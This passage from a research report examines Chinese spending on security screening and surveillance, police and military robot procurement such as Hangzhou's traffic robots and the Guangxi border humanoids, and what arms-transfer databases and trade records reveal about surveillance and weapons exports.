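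Labour and equipment costs can be widely scattered, as they are for the security checks at Chinese stations, hospitals and public buildings. *Security Gates of China* (2026), by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, estimates that people pass through these checks about 90 million times a day. It puts the industry's annual output at about 120 billion yuan, of which 94 billion goes to labour, 19.5 billion to equipment and 6.5 billion to projects abroad.

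Who pays for metro security checks varies by city. In Shanghai the metro company pays. In Shenzhen the police pay, and their audit report did not disclose a line for metro screening and guard subsidies until 2024. In Beijing several transport bodies share the cost, while cities such as Hefei and Qingdao pay from the public budget. Outside the metro, screening costs are spread across just as many kinds of budget. Courts pay for screening from their judicial police budgets, hospitals include it in wider safety programmes, and office buildings may treat it as a property service.

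There is good evidence that the spending is scattered, but little for Sinopsis's conclusion that the state scattered it deliberately to keep it inconspicuous. Metro companies, courts and hospitals have separate budgets that cover many other things, and each would probably record its guards under the nearest available heading even if nobody wanted to hide them. Whatever the reason, no single account gives a city's total.

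The 120 billion yuan is an estimate, but the labour figure is plausible. Sinopsis counts 1.1 to 1.3 million screeners and puts their median pay at about 4,500 yuan a month. If average pay is close to the median, wages come to between 59 and 70 billion yuan a year. That leaves 24 to 35 billion of the labour figure for insurance, management and the security companies' profits. Equipment accounts for only about 17 percent of the industry's spending inside China, so security screening is mostly a labour business.

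Machines have also started to replace people in security screening. The Guangzhou Metro cut its X-ray image examiners from more than 2,400 to fewer than 70, according to Sinopsis, which describes technological substitution as under way. The number of civil aviation screeners fell by 1,132 in 2025, or about 1.4 percent, the first annual decline on record. The aviation decline could have other causes, but the metro's cut is too large to be normal turnover. Both figures come from staff counts, and neither would have appeared in a budget that listed screening under property services. There is no sign that the metro doubted its examiners' loyalty, so it more likely wanted to lower labour costs.

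### Surveillance purchases in seven local budgets

ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* compares surveillance purchases with other local government spending in seven Chinese cities and districts. Batke and Ohlberg chose places where their program had extracted prices from most of the procurement notices, so the seven are not a representative sample of China. They added up the awards and compared the totals with the published budgets of local bureaus, although they could not find a budget for every bureau and year.

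In 2018, Party and government offices in Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people in Henan province, spent 270 million yuan on surveillance, almost as much as the city's education budget and 2.5 times its budget for environmental protection. Fengtai, a Beijing district of 2 million people, spent 127 million yuan on surveillance. Its police spent nearly 2 billion yuan that year, and its education commission nearly 6 billion.

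Zhoukou's education budget is doubtful evidence that the city put surveillance ahead of almost everything else. A budget of little more than 270 million yuan would be about 25 yuan per resident, compared with nearly 3,000 in Fengtai, and no city could run its schools on that. The Zhoukou figure probably covers only the city-level education bureau, while the counties below it pay for most schools. If so, the comparison reflects how school funding is divided between levels of government more than it reflects the city's priorities.

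ChinaFile suggested that the Beijing district of Fengtai may have spent less because it already had an extensive system or needed less for its smaller population, or that its officials may have withheld notices. Population can explain the lower total, but Fengtai spent more per resident, about 64 yuan compared with about 25 in Zhoukou. Its surveillance spending still seems modest relative to its large police budget.

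Batke and Ohlberg also could not tell how much of the surveillance spending was already in the police budgets, so they did not add the two together, which could have counted the same cameras twice. Other purchases appeared in neither figure. A notice from Shawan county in Xinjiang listed a budget of zero yuan for a project estimated to cost 105.1 million, because a partnership with private investors would pay for it. Central subsidies also complicate comparisons between localities. Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, received 23 million yuan from Beijing to build and upgrade its video-sharing platforms.

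### A decade of spending on police computers

The official accounts lack a national trend, but figures published in September 2026 seem to offer one. China's spending on information technology for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, according to *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times. Tay credits the numbers to a recent China Daily report and does not explain who compiled them or what they include. The quoted growth rate of 8.96 percent a year has the precision of commercial market research, so the series may not come from government accounts.

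Other figures suggest that the category is narrow. Assuming steady growth, the series implies national spending of about 12.8 billion yuan in 2017. Xinjiang alone committed 14.9 billion to security partnerships that year, including construction. Analysts put the cost of China's first generation of surveillance infrastructure, built about a decade ago, at around 300 billion yuan, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times investigation. The IT series totals only about 190 billion over all eleven years. It must leave out much of the cost of the surveillance build-out, perhaps including cameras, cables and civil works.

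In the same investigation, the Financial Times examined 12 tenders for AI upgrades, with budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. These sums were modest, apparently because local authorities were adding software to the existing network instead of building a new one. In some places they replaced only the servers that process the video. A police force could therefore gain much more automated analysis even in a year when its equipment spending fell.

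The growth in IT spending also looks less striking beside the growth of police budgets. Spending on ordinary police rose from 361 billion yuan in 2012 to 832.7 billion in 2022, about 8.7 percent a year, partly because the police took over the border guards. The two growth rates cover different periods but are close enough that IT may have kept roughly the same share of police spending. The 25.5 billion yuan spent on IT in 2025 equalled only about 3 percent of police spending in 2022.

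A comparison with wages is rougher because the national accounts do not list police pay separately. Zenz and Leibold put the national total at 2.625 million police. If each cost about 80,000 yuan a year, Zenz's 2016 figure for a member of the armed police, the wage bill would have been around 210 billion yuan. IT spending grew by 14.7 billion yuan over the decade, which equals 7 percent of that bill. Chinese pay almost certainly rose by much more than 7 percent in ten years, so the police probably added far more yuan to their spending on people than to their spending on computers.

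The answer could be different in percentage terms. If the number of officers stayed constant, average pay would have had to rise by 136 percent between 2015 and 2025 to match the growth in IT spending. If pay rose by less, IT spending grew relative to wages even though the number of officers did not fall.

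## Recent orders for police robots, drones and border machines

Police budgets show how much is spent on equipment, but rarely what the equipment does. Tender documents and deployment reports are better for that. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese police and other public bodies were buying or testing many kinds of machines, from robots that direct traffic to equipment that jams drones. The cases below are examples, not a full count.

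### An automated store for riot gear

In July 2026 the Pudong branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau invited bids for "smart police-equipment rooms" (智能警械室), with a budget of 1.8 million yuan. The quantities imply six rooms in local police units, at 300,000 yuan each. Bids were due on 18 August, and the winner would have 45 working days from signing the contract to install everything. The police reserved the order for small businesses and barred imported products.

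The rooms are for protective and riot equipment, such as stab-proof vests, shields, helmets, batons, riot fencing and long steel forks. The list does not include firearms, though it is not exhaustive. The supplier would attach up to 3,000 radio tags to the equipment, or about 500 per room.

An officer who wants a shield applies online for approval. The officer opens the door with a face scan, fingerprint, card or password. Anyone forced to open it can use a special card or code that sets off an alarm. Inside, antennas read the tag on the shield, a camera checks the officer's face, and the officer confirms the withdrawal on a touchscreen. The system unlocks the door to let the officer out only after these steps. It records who took what and when, and warns if an item is missing or overdue or a withdrawal breaks the rules.

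The Pudong headquarters would be able to search and analyse the records of every room. The police marked this as an important requirement, and bidders had to promise that their products could connect to the internal police network.

People still run the storerooms. Staff carry out inspections and count stock with handheld scanners, and the software has separate accounts for chief administrators, storeroom managers, ordinary users and auditors. The police wanted to close loopholes in manual record-keeping, which could save storeroom managers some time. But the stated purpose is only to make equipment management more "intelligent", and the police requirements do not mention cutting any posts.

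This is a plausible routine purchase, since any police force needs to know where its batons are. The system would also give headquarters more control over officers' access to equipment, though it couldn't make them use it. Commanders could see how many shields had left each station, and someone with administrator rights could apparently refuse a request. But the police required the rooms to keep working without a network connection and send their records later, so officers could still withdraw equipment if headquarters lost contact with the station. The police seem to have cared more about keeping equipment available than about being able to lock it away remotely.

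Some of the wording is a poor guide to what the police wanted. The requirements for the "AI voice broadcast system" describe software that can withstand the noise and heat of factory workshops, so somebody probably copied them from a brochure for an industrial product. The AI is mainly a program that reads warnings aloud. A count of police orders that mention AI would include this one, although its 1.8 million yuan also pays for slogans and decorative wall panels.

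The file also requires the supplier to make sure that the documents it hands over contain no state secrets, police work secrets or sensitive information, because the police may put them online. The supplier needs permission to use the project in its publicity, so outsiders may not be able to find the missing details in its announcements.

### Jamming other people's drones

In another Shanghai order, the Public Security Bureau's Yangpu branch invited bids in April 2026 to lease it equipment for finding and stopping drones flown by other people. The equipment was for three fixed sites until the end of 2026, at a cost of up to 1.2 million yuan. The order's title, 智能无人机管控设备租赁 ("lease of intelligent drone control equipment"), is easy to misread as a lease of drones.

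The equipment picks up a drone's radio signals within about 4 to 5 kilometres. It then shows the drone's position, height and route on a map, and in some cases the position of its pilot. A directional antenna can jam the drone's signals within 1 to 3 kilometres, forcing it to land or driving it away. The jammer has to respond within five seconds.

Much of this is automatic. One of the detectors must be able to turn the jammer towards the drone, and the sites must connect to a citywide police system that allows remote control. The requirements do not specify whether an officer has to approve each use of the jammer. The jammer is the clearest case among the Shanghai orders of a machine that acts against a target, but it acts against a drone, and police still have to go and find the pilot.

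The supplier's employees may do some of the work too. They must be able to operate the equipment and monitor the citywide system, and must have experience countering drones at major security events. The supplier must also send technical staff when the police guard such an event. Like Shanghai's hiring of drone pilots, the order could leave the police more dependent on a private company.

The Yangpu police said they placed the order because the city's police headquarters had told the districts to control drones and because Yangpu had blind spots in its coverage.

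### The police robot standard

Neither of these orders is for a robot. China has had a standard for police robots since 1 September 2021, when the Ministry of Public Security's *Police robotic systems general technical requirements* (GA/T 1776-2021) took effect. It is a recommended standard, so manufacturers generally have to follow it only if a contract or regulation requires them to.

The standard covers terminology, the classification of robots and technical requirements for developing and producing them. Under the standard, a police robot is part of a system that also includes a control device, charging and other support equipment, a communications network and a platform for managing the robots. The control device connects to the robot by cable or radio.

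The standard also requires compliance with parts of other standards. Three of these set out tests for whether electronic equipment keeps working when exposed to static electricity, strong radio fields and power surges. Others cover the safety of alarm equipment, personal assistance robots and robots in general. These rules cover a machine's safety and reliability, but not when it may use force or who must approve that use.

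In a draft English translation, the standard defines police robots as "robots that assist or replace the police in performing police duties". Because the definition covers both uses, a tender that cites the standard does not show whether the police want robots to help officers or to replace them.

A citation of the police standard GA/T 1776-2021 does not prove that an order came from the police. *特种巡逻机器人通用技术要求* (2024), an industry association's standard for special patrol robots, also refers to it, so a search for the number could turn up robots for private guards. Several robot companies helped write the association's standard, and at least four of its drafters appear to have worked on the police one.

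### Hangzhou's traffic robots

The best-documented deployment is in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 robots began directing traffic on 1 May 2026. The police developed the robots with a local company, SUPCON Information. According to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), work began in June 2025, and the team collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 junctions.

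The robots are 1.88 metres tall and move on wheels. They make standard police hand signals in time with the traffic lights, give directions, and warn cyclists and e-bike riders who stop over the line or ride without a helmet. If someone ignores three warnings, the robot sends a record of the suspected violation to a police warning centre.

A SUPCON manager told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between set positions without remote control, and that police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The robots carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

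Claims about their results are much harder to assess. By late June, the city government reported, the robots had worked 647.7 hours and issued more than 25,000 warnings, an average of one every 1 minute 43 seconds. It did not say whether it had added up the hours of all 15 robots. If it had, each robot worked about 43 hours in two months, or about 45 minutes a day. But the total is also close to 11 hours a day for the 59 days from 1 May to 28 June, which matches the robots' working day, so it may count each hour once for the whole squad. In that case, each robot gave a warning only about once every 26 minutes. Neither figure is evidence that the robots were doing the work of 15 full-time traffic officers.

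The number of warnings then rose quickly. By 20 August SUPCON was claiming more than 170,000. If the two counts are comparable, the robots went from issuing about 420 warnings a day to about 2,800. An upgrade may explain part of the increase. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported that the first robots could watch only one direction at a junction, while the upgraded ones can turn to follow the traffic. It also gave a higher total of 230,000, which it attributed to police data.

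LaPresse also reported the most important claim here, that the robots had reduced pressure on police by 30 to 50 percent during peak hours at major junctions. It did not explain how the police had measured "pressure", which could mean the number of officers on duty, the hours they worked or how busy they felt. A useful test would compare officers' hours at junctions with robots and at similar junctions without them, before and after the robots arrived.

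SUPCON's claims have the same weakness. The company said its robots had helped reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and stopping over the line by more than 40 percent, and that they recognized violations with over 95 percent accuracy. Reuters could not verify the company's figures for warnings and violations, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Even if the accuracy figure is right, up to 5 percent of the warnings could have been mistaken, or 8,500 out of 170,000.

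Officers' accounts suggest that the robots are changing what police do more than how many police there are. Chen Sanchuan, the deputy head of a traffic squadron, told People's Daily that the robots took over routine work and left officers more time for accidents and emergencies. During one evening rush hour, he directed traffic on one side of a junction while a robot worked on the other. Even if the robots eventually replaced traffic officers, a ruler would still need as many people to break up a protest.

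SUPCON said that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of 2026. The company sells these robots, so it has a commercial interest in forecasting growth.

### Patrols in Shenzhen and other cities

Reports from Shenzhen describe a wider range of machines but are less reliable. NDTV Profit (2026), an Indian business news site, reported in September that a robotic police station had opened in the city's Bantian area, with humanoid and wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol vehicles. The machines could reportedly patrol by themselves, detect suspicious behaviour and respond to emergencies. NDTV Profit took part of this from social media posts and did not say how many machines there were, who had bought them or what they cost.

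At least one of the machines may not have been new. NDTV Profit described a humanoid about 1.38 metres tall and weighing roughly 40 kilograms. The PM01, a robot of the same height and weight from the Shenzhen company EngineAI, was already patrolling with a police officer outside a shopping mall in February 2025, according to EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025). It wore police gear, but that does not prove that the police had bought it. Photographs in Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) show another humanoid directing traffic in the city's Futian district in August 2026. The same set includes humanoids delivering food and making ice cream, so the traffic robot may have been partly a showcase for the city's robot industry.

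Chinese authorities said that the robots would assist officers, not replace them, by taking over repetitive work. Only staff records could confirm this, but robots in other cities also depended on people nearby. *Police Robots on Patrol in Chengdu* (Gong, 2025), a state newspaper report, describes five robots that began patrolling Tianfu Square alongside police in the summer of 2025. They usually worked in pairs, changed over every two to three hours, and sent video and alerts to the officers around them. The city was preparing to host the World Games, so police would have wanted extra help whatever they thought of their staff.

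The Beijing municipal government's *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025) describes a patrol system with two robot dogs in an industrial zone. The claim in its title is also hard to interpret, because the system included 18 self-driving vehicles and 15 patrol cars with human crews. If patrols did become four times as efficient, the self-driving vehicles probably contributed more than the dogs.

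A similar trial in Shanghai was more explicitly meant to save money. In September 2025 a development zone in Baoshan district, working with Shanghai University, began testing six robot dogs and some drones on its streets, parks and building sites. The dogs can walk by themselves and find badly parked shared bikes, but their alerts go to a control system that notifies guards or law enforcement. According to City News Service's *Shanghai deploys robot dogs, drones for city patrols* (2025), local officials hoped to save millions of yuan a year in security costs once the system was fully deployed. Savings on that scale would probably mean employing fewer guards, but it was a business district that wanted them, so the trial doesn't show police trying to do without officers.

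### The claim of a tenfold gain

Li Weiqing and colleagues at the People's Public Security University of China, the country's top police academy, estimated that a typical police robot could patrol 80 kilometres of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an average officer's workload. This is a much larger claim than the Hangzhou police make. Chen reported the study in the South China Morning Post before 2025, in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*. The estimate used field data from Hangzhou, but it predates the traffic robots that started work there in 2026.

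Some of the gain may come from working longer hours. A robot running day and night needs to average only 3.3 kilometres an hour to cover 80 kilometres, which is slower than most people walk. An officer walking at 4 kilometres an hour for a full eight-hour shift would cover 32 kilometres. The tenfold figure implies that the average officer covers less than 8 kilometres a day, presumably because officers spend much of their time talking to people, dealing with incidents and writing reports. A robot that covers the distance without doing these things does not do the work of ten officers.

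The number of checks has a similar problem. A robot may be able to compare 200 faces with a police database in a day, but an officer has to stop anyone it matches. If 2 percent of the checks produced a match, one robot would give officers four more people to stop each day. More robots could then mean more work for officers, as Xu found with alerts about petitioners' travel.

Another reason for caution is that the government funded the study to assess national demand for police robots, and the academy trains police. The estimate measures what a machine could do in principle. It does not show that any force with robots managed with a tenth of its patrol officers, or even with fewer than before. Independent checks would have been difficult at the time because, according to Chen, the government kept secret most information about the number and performance of police robots.

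### Humanoids in military records

China's military also began looking for humanoid robots. In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited bids for a humanoid robot, with installation and training. It wanted just one, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the review. A notice issued four months later, with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main research institution, was for a system to help humanoids perceive their surroundings and handle objects. A third document, from June 2026, listed a budget of roughly $300,000 for a system to gather and label sensor data for humanoids, including information about the ground they could cross.

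These are orders for research equipment. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had won the 2025 tenders or which robots any winners had supplied. It also found no evidence that an operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid. Military secrecy could hide such a deployment, but there are technical reasons to doubt that one exists. Humanoids still used a lot of energy and were unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, offers a system that lets a person control its Fuxi humanoid remotely, so the robot does not have to make every decision itself.

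Some of the military's plans do involve replacing people who use force. In an August 2025 paper, defence university researchers described six robots helping troops clear an enemy-held building, with equipment the researchers thought might be available in five to ten years. A July 2025 PLA Daily article discussed how a robot might receive permission to fire at a living target after a person had verified the target.

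This is weak evidence about policing, because armies have a strong reason to want robots even if they don't worry about disobedience: robots can keep soldiers from being killed. A commander who trusts his troops completely would still prefer to send a machine into a defended building first. Police, unlike assault troops, mostly deal with civilians, and the paper on urban assault did not specify how the robots would handle encounters with them. A humanoid in a military laboratory also does not show what a city police force wants or can afford.

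Military research is still relevant, because China used its army against protesters in 1989 and the military could pass its technology on to the People's Armed Police. The Reuters review also describes a competition at the defence university in June 2025 that included a scenario in which robots checked identities, patrolled and carried out discipline inspections at military bases. This is closer to domestic control than the battlefield plans are, because the robots would be supervising soldiers, whom a ruler depends on. But it was a scenario in a student-style contest, and nobody has shown that the PLA ordered robots for this purpose.

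### The humanoids at Guangxi's border

The largest robot order connected with border security also shows how headlines can mislead. In November 2025 UBTech Robotics, a Shenzhen company, won a 264 million yuan contract in Fangchenggang, a Guangxi city near the Vietnamese border. IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* described this as a $37 million contract with the Chinese government for humanoids to patrol the border and carry out inspections. A reader could easily conclude that China's border force had spent $37 million on robot guards.

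But UBTech's contract was for a centre to collect data from humanoid robots and test them, together with an AI education project, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*. ForkLog, citing a South China Morning Post article, reported that the other party was a humanoid robotics centre in Fangchenggang, not a border force. The border work was a pilot project in which UBTech's Walker S2 robots were to guide travellers, help manage crowds, patrol, move goods and provide commercial services. Since the list includes guiding travellers and commercial services, managing crowds probably means directing queues, not dispersing protesters.

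The robots had started work at the crossing by July 2026, according to *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych* (Wojciechowska, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site. Wojciechowska put the project's value at almost $40 million. That is close to the value of the whole contract, an unknown share of which is for the education project and the testing centre, so it is not the price of border security alone.

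An earlier order supports the view that Guangxi was mainly investing in robot development. In October 2025 UBTech won another contract in the region, for 126 million yuan, to equip a data collection and testing centre, again with the Walker S2. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) describes the robot as having "full autonomy", but the need for a centre to test it and collect training data casts doubt on that description.

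The Fangchenggang contract was worth more than 120 times the PLA's $300,000 data system. Data from a civilian centre could eventually help police and soldiers. Their own orders would then show only a small part of the investment behind their machines.

In an undated notice, the Hong Kong Police Force announced a six-month trial of its first patrol robot at a border crossing, in the departure hall at the Hong Kong end of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macao. The robot can patrol by itself at any hour, but it also has a button that connects members of the public to an officer, so someone has to be available to answer.

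### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the Hong Kong trial because its date is uncertain. "None reported" means the available accounts mention no ability to use force, which is weaker than evidence that the machine has none.

| Case | Buyer or operator | Function | Autonomy | Ability to apply force | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart equipment rooms, 2026 | Pudong police, Shanghai | Store and track riot gear | Checks identity and blocks unauthorized withdrawals | None | Better equipment management |
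| Counter-drone sites, 2026 | Yangpu police, Shanghai | Find and jam drones | Detects and aims automatically; approval for jamming unspecified | Against drones | City instructions and gaps in coverage |
| Traffic robots, 2026 | Hangzhou traffic police | Direct traffic and give warnings | Work without remote control, under police monitoring | None | Free officers from routine work |
| Robot police station, 2026 | Bantian, Shenzhen; buyer unnamed | Patrol and raise alerts | Reportedly patrol by themselves | None reported | Assist officers |
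| Square patrols, 2025 | Chengdu police | Send video and alerts | Work beside officers | None reported | Assist officers |
| Robot dogs, 2025 | Development zone and university, Shanghai | Watch streets and building sites | Walk by themselves; people respond to alerts | None reported | Lower security costs |
| One humanoid, 2025 | PLA | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Humanoid data system, 2026 | PLA | Collect and label training data | Not applicable | None | Develop humanoids |
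| Border humanoids, 2025–2026 | Robotics centre, Fangchenggang | Collect data; guide travellers and patrol in a pilot | "Full autonomy" claimed | None reported | Robot development and border assistance |

The most autonomous police machines in the table are the traffic robots, which can do nothing to people who ignore them. The Yangpu jammers can act against a target, but not against a person. The only buyer that said it hoped to spend less on security was the development zone, which has no riot police to replace. None of the police buyers published how many officers did the work before and after the machines arrived, so even the Hangzhou claim of 30 to 50 percent is not enough to tell whether the police needed fewer people.

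## Arms transfer databases, trade data and what sellers disclose

Most of the evidence so far comes from buyers, who can withhold it. Sales may also appear in export records and licences, and in what sellers publish to attract more customers. These sources are most useful for countries that import their police equipment, and least useful where domestic companies supply the police with small machines, as in China.

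### What SIPRI counts as a weapon

The Arms Transfers Database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is the best-known record of the arms trade and covers transfers since 1950. It includes only what SIPRI calls major weapons, because there is too little public information to track everything else. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, a drone must weigh at least 150 kilograms when loaded to be included, unless it is a one-way attack drone, which SIPRI treats as a missile. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, and a surveillance sensor must have a range of at least 25 kilometres. Armoured vehicles have no minimum size, but SIPRI leaves out trucks with lightly armoured cabins. It also leaves out rifles, ammunition and support equipment.

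These rules exclude police cameras, shields, tear gas, patrol robots and nearly all police drones. An imported armoured carrier for a riot unit could qualify, because SIPRI counts deliveries to paramilitary forces, "including some police forces", if the equipment has a military purpose. Hangzhou's traffic robots, which the police developed with a local company, would be excluded whatever their weight because they were not imported.

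The threshold for drones has also changed. An older SIPRI page, *Coverage*, set it at 20 kilograms for surveillance drones, so anyone comparing an old download with a new one should check which rule applied. A typical police camera drone weighs far less than even the lower threshold.

SIPRI measures volume in its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV). It starts from the known production costs of a core set of weapons and values other weapons by comparing their size, performance and equipment with those of the core set. One new F-15 Advanced Eagle fighter is worth 75 million TIV, so the six that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 count as 450 million. A used weapon is worth 40 percent of a new one. The four second-hand Rafale fighters that France delivered to Croatia that year therefore count as 88 million TIV instead of 220 million. The unit represents military resources, not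 money, so it can show whether a country's imports of heavy weapons are growing but cannot be compared with a police budget.

SIPRI's arms transfers database also relies partly on sellers, since its sources include company press releases as well as newspapers, trade periodicals and government reports. SIPRI often has to estimate numbers or dates because these sources disagree.

### Following one drone through four records

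Other official records cover some of what SIPRI leaves out. Each year, governments can voluntarily report imports and exports of seven types of heavy weapon, such as tanks, warships and missiles, to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Register's drone category is for armed drones. SIPRI uses the Register as a source, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation.

Customs statistics include far more goods because officials classify almost everything that crosses a border. Since 2022, the international customs codes have had a separate heading for unmanned aircraft, divided by weight. But the codes don't identify who will use the goods, and some categories are missing or too broad. The Igarapé Institute's *Mapping Arms Data*, which accompanied a visualization of the small arms trade, warned that its data included only a subset of small arms and light weapons.

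Some governments publish lists or totals of export licences, which are permissions to sell controlled goods abroad. A licence does not prove that the seller shipped anything. National figures are also hard to compare because, as SIPRI points out, governments have no agreed definition of "arms" and use different lists of goods.

Cambridgeshire police paid £13,335.32 for two drones made by the Chinese company DJI, each weighing about 2 kilograms.

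| Record | Would the drones appear? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI database | No, they are far too light | A drone of 150 kg or more, with a military purpose, for a force SIPRI covers |
| UN Register | No, they are unarmed | An armed drone, and a government that chose to report it |
| Customs statistics | Yes, among all imported drones of 250 g to 7 kg | Nothing, since the public totals do not name the police |
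| Export licences | Probably not | Features or a destination that required a licence |

Even the customs figure may be for an earlier month if a distributor imported the drones and kept them in stock. The police force's own notice is much more informative because it lists the buyer, model, price and purpose. If police in Shanghai bought the same drones from DJI, the sale would not appear in any of the four records, because nothing would have crossed a border.

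Customs data would also miss equipment that police add later. Tay describes a single-seat Chinese aircraft, the ZR-028, that is sold to police in China with net launchers and tyre spikes. Foreign buyers get the same aircraft without this equipment, for tourism and sport. A foreign police force could add its own equipment after import, and the import record would be the same as a tour operator's.

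### Who buys surveillance AI from China

Software is even harder to trace, because no trade code covers artificial intelligence. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, therefore built their own list of international sales. They first confirmed real deals in 313 of the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They then searched for sales by every company in the report and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. They used software to extract the details from company websites and news reports, and research assistants checked the results.

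The researchers found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. To see how many deals their software missed, the researchers checked 206 Google sources that it had rejected and found two errors.

A list compiled from announcements will have gaps. Contract values were available for only about 80 deals, or about 5 percent. The median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for the rest. The other deals have no values or quantities, so a few cameras for a bridge count as much as a system for a whole city. The list also includes sales to private companies. American sellers might not announce sales to autocracies, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons.

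China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57. To judge whether China was unusually strong in surveillance AI, the researchers compared its exports of that technology with its exports of other advanced technologies, using customs categories that include steam turbines and radioactive materials. They estimated that China's advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in AI than in the other technologies.

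That estimate is hard to reconcile with another in the same article. The regression behind the first implies that China was about 12 percentage points more likely to sell a country surveillance AI than to sell it another advanced technology. A later regression, on Chinese exports alone, implies that China was 38 to 60 points less likely to do so, depending on the buyer's political system. The count of countries is a safer guide to China's reach.

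There is better evidence that China sells disproportionately to less democratic governments. Autocracies and weak democracies bought less surveillance AI overall than strong democracies, averaging 8.5 deals each compared with 18.2. But they made more deals with China (2.2 versus 1.6) and fewer with the United States (0.8 versus 2.4). After adjustment for wealth, distance and trade in other technologies, China was an estimated 22 points more likely to sell AI to them (standard error 10 points), while American exports showed no such bias.

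Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. One standard deviation more unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal that year, with a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The researchers found no such pattern in strong democracies, or in the less democratic countries' purchases from the United States. This is weaker evidence than the rise in Chinese police contracts that *AI-tocracy* found in the quarter after unrest, because annual data can't show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year.

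Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. The arms data came from SIPRI, so this finding concerns tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, nearly all of which need crews. Governments facing unrest were apparently equipping their soldiers as well as watching the public, which would be surprising if they were trying to do without soldiers. The timing may be misleading, though, because governments usually order heavy weapons long before they receive them.

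The article's most dramatic comparison is also its least certain. Only 1 of 21 less democratic countries that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that imported little. If the imports made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The article acknowledges the small sample and does not claim that the imports caused the accompanying decline in election quality. It suggests that both may result from a government's wish for more control.

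### Twenty-nine weapons and the survival of autocracies

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) examines whether better weapons keep autocrats in power by tracing the spread of 29 military technologies among all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. The technologies belong to six groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. SIPRI's database leaves out small arms and machine guns, so a researcher who relied on it alone would miss some of the weapons most useful against a crowd.

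The study's index of how advanced a country's weapons were counts each technology equally. A ruler who expects a revolt has more reason to buy weapons, so simply comparing the index with changes of government would be misleading. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby countries.

ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* summarizes research concluding that the spread of advanced weapons had impeded democratization. According to the summary, autocracies with the most advanced weapons were 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in a given year than those with the least advanced. This difference accumulates over time. For example, if the yearly chance were 2 percent for autocracies with the least advanced weapons and 0.7 percent for those with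 the most advanced, about 33 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second would become democratic within 20 years.

Weapons spread faster than economic development, partly because of low prices, and some of the world's poorest countries now have weapon types that are only a few decades old. Asger Mose Wingender contrasts this with Western Europe, where governments had to pay for wars by taxing their citizens, who often demanded the vote in return.

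*A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (Sen, Maitra and Cameron, 2023), a replication, supports the original study's main result but raises a doubt about its method. The estimates barely changed when Sen and colleagues gave older weapons less weight, then left out one country, decade or region at a time. But the method assumes that other countries' weapons affect a country's chance of democracy only through the weapons it acquires itself. The original study had found no link between those foreign weapons and a country's income, trade or wars. Using a different test that shuffled the data 1,000 times, Sen and colleagues found statistically significant links with all three. They cautioned that limited computing power had forced them to simplify the test. If the links are real, regional wealth or war might explain part of the result.

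The study shows that technology can help an autocrat survive even when he still depends on soldiers. A machine gun lets a few soldiers stop a crowd that once would have taken many soldiers to stop, but somebody has to fire it. Xu Qinxian had armoured vehicles and could still refuse to lead them into Beijing. The data end in 2010, before police robots were common enough to study, so they give no direct evidence of what happens when a weapon needs no operator.

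### Catalogues and trade fairs

The Omega Research Foundation, a British organization, tracks much of the equipment that SIPRI leaves out, such as batons, restraints and electric-shock weapons. Over 30 years it has collected catalogues, trade publications and exhibitor lists, according to its *Archive*. These sources can show that a product exists and which companies sell it, even when no buyer has published an order.

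Amnesty International (2014) reported that its joint research with the Omega Research Foundation had identified more than 130 Chinese companies making or trading potentially dangerous police equipment, compared with 28 a decade earlier. Some of the growth may reflect better searching or more companies advertising online. A briefing by the Omega Research Foundation (2026) covers exports and imports of police equipment from 2021 to 2025 by countries that want to join the European Union. Amnesty International has acknowledged, however, that it is not always possible to trace a particular weapon's supply chain.

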